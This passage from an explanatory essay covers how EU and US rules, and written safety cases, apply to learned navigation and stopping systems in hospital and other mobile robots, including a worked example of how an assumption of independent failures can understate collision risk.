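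Suppose two hospital robots use the same neural network to steer. The first has a conventional safety-rated scanner that stops it for people. The second has no scanner, and a separate neural network stops it based on camera images. The stopping network performs a safety function, so it could require assessment by a notified body. The steering network probably doesn't require this, unless the manufacturer relies on it to reduce a risk.

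A learned safety filter performs a safety function if the manufacturer counts it as protection for patients, but it may not be subject to the requirement if the manufacturer leaves it out of the risk assessment and relies on the scanner. This gives companies a reason to keep a conventional stop circuit, which seems good for safety. However, an outside assessor may then never examine the part of the robot that chooses where to go.

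The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), in an article promoting the testing company Intertek's services, argues that the term includes a network whose parameters are fixed after training, because such a network can still be unpredictable. On this reading, almost any learned component with a safety function would need outside assessment.

A wide definition is reasonable as a safety policy, since a frozen network can still fail to recognise a child, but it is less convincing as a reading of the law. The regulation requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its life, which seems to describe a machine that continues to change. A testing company also gains customers from a wide definition. Until there is an authoritative interpretation, a manufacturer using a frozen network to detect people would be wise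 to involve a notified body early.

The regulation adds requirements for self-evolving control systems designed to work with some autonomy. The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The regulation also forbids changes to the machine's settings during learning if they could lead to a hazardous situation. For example, a hospital robot could not lawfully learn how close it may pass to patients by trying distances short enough that they could make a patient stumble.

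The machine must also record data on safety-related decisions by its safety software, and keep the data for a year. The data could help explain why a robot failed to stop. But the regulation limits their purpose to showing an authority that the machine complies with the law, so an injured patient can't rely on this provision to obtain them. The provision also doesn't clearly cover a navigation policy that has no safety function.

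Before July 2026, a learned safety system in a robot could have come under the detailed requirements of both the EU's Machinery Regulation and its AI Act. That month, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, moved machinery to a section of the AI Act under which most of that Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply directly. Instead, the European Commission has to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

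EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation from a French occupational risk body, lists anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect people among the technology affected. In principle, manufacturers will no longer have to assess such components separately under each law. EUROGIP says that the aim is to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, but that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

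The Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component so that software intended only to improve convenience or performance doesn't fulfil a safety function. But the definition still includes a component whose failure endangers people, and a navigation policy that could drive a robot into a patient seems to qualify. A system is high-risk under this part of the Act only if the product also needs an independent assessment, so many such policies may not be high-risk anyway.

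The deadline for the Machinery Regulation's additional AI requirements falls a little over 18 months after the regulation starts to apply. The existing safety requirements apply in the meantime. Where harmonised standards under the AI Act are available, manufacturers may also use them to show that they meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

The machinery-safety consultancy IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives asked to delay several requirements, including those for self-evolving control systems, because many standards would arrive late. In April 2026, the Machinery Expert Group was still waiting for the first official list of standards for the new regulation. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime, and to consider the latest scientific knowledge in order to limit their liability.

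Industry's complaint is fair, because a small manufacturer can't easily prove that a new system is safe without an agreed test. But a delay would not make the robots safer. Without a suitable standard, a manufacturer can use a slower robot or a conventional scanner and leave the learned safety function for a later model.

### American rules

The United States has no single equivalent law for mobile robots. Employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. A warehouse that ignored R15.08 wouldn't automatically breach this duty, but an inspector could use the standard as evidence that the hazard was well known and that practical precautions existed.

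Home robots generally don't need government approval before sale. Manufacturers have to report certain dangerous defects to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and the agency can seek a recall. Injured people can also sue. These rules give companies a reason to make safe products, but much of the enforcement happens after something has gone wrong. A hospital or warehouse can demand stronger evidence of safety in its purchase contract, but a person buying one robot vacuum usually can't.

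### What the rules ask of a learned policy

The standards and laws above address learned navigation mostly indirectly, through requirements on the machine that uses it. The robot must detect people, stop in time, stay in its permitted area and remain safe when a part fails. These requirements are sensible, but a robot with a mediocre navigation policy could meet them by stopping very often.

The Machinery Regulation doesn't set a minimum success rate or a maximum collision rate for a navigation policy, or specify how many new buildings the manufacturer must test it in. Its general requirement to assess foreseeable conditions could support such tests, since hospital staff can predict that someone will park a bed in an unusual place or wax the floor. The manufacturer has to decide how much evidence is enough.

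Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must communicate to operators, in a comprehensible way, what it will do and why. This requirement is particularly difficult for a neural network to meet. A robot can show its intended turn with a light or an arrow on the floor, but giving the true reason is harder because a learned policy may not contain an explicit one. A plausible explanation from a language model wouldn't solve this unless engineers could show that it matched the cause of the movement.

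The regulation requires a record of safety software versions to be kept for five years after each upload. After an accident, an authority can use this record to establish which version was running. But the record doesn't help the manufacturer decide how many tests to repeat when an update changes the robot's policy.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 and written mainly for self-driving vehicles, uses this approach. It lists the topics the argument should address but doesn't require a particular sensor or set a pass mark for driving. This suits learned policies, for which there may be no established test.

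For a hospital robot, the main claim might be that it can deliver meals on four named corridors without an unacceptable risk of injury. The argument could then have these parts:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy rarely drives towards people | Varied trials on the four corridors | More visitors than in the trials |
| The stop circuit prevents most remaining collisions | Braking and detection tests with a full load | A person below the scanner's plane |
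| The robot doesn't block an escape route | Alarm and network-failure tests | A new parking place for beds |
| The evidence stays valid | Controls on updates and reviews of near misses | An unrecorded software change |

The third column is important because an argument can look complete until someone questions an assumption. Suppose the robot makes 50 trips a day and the policy steers it dangerously towards someone on 2% of them, or once a day. If the stop circuit prevents 99 out of 100 of these collisions, the hospital would expect one contact about every 100 days.

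That calculation assumes that the two systems fail independently. If one in ten of the dangerous approaches involves somebody the scanner can't detect, such as a patient on the floor, the hospital would expect a contact about every nine days. The risk would be 11 times the estimate, with the same policy and scanner, because the engineers tested the two parts separately and multiplied the results.

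A safety case makes this assumption visible, so a reviewer can ask for a test with a dummy on the floor. A certificate for the scanner alone wouldn't reveal the problem. This is a strong reason to require a safety case for a learned policy, even when the law allows manufacturers to assess their own robots.

The main criticism of safety cases is that people often write them after deciding to use the system. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that a team asked to show that a system is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. The official British inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that a widespread belief that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined the work on its safety case, which missed serious dangers.

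Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* advises makers of AI-enabled machinery to build a "defensible safety case" before January 2027. Starting early is sensible, but a team that wants a defensible document may choose tests the robot is likely to pass. If the sales date is already fixed, the team also has a reason to describe each failure as an exception.

Hospitals can reduce this risk by setting the conditions for refusal before the trials begin. They can also pay a separate team to look for flaws in the safety argument, and let that team choose some of the tests. The reviewers need access to failed runs and the authority to delay the robot's introduction. The safety case can help a hospital decide whether to use the robot only if refusal is a possible outcome.
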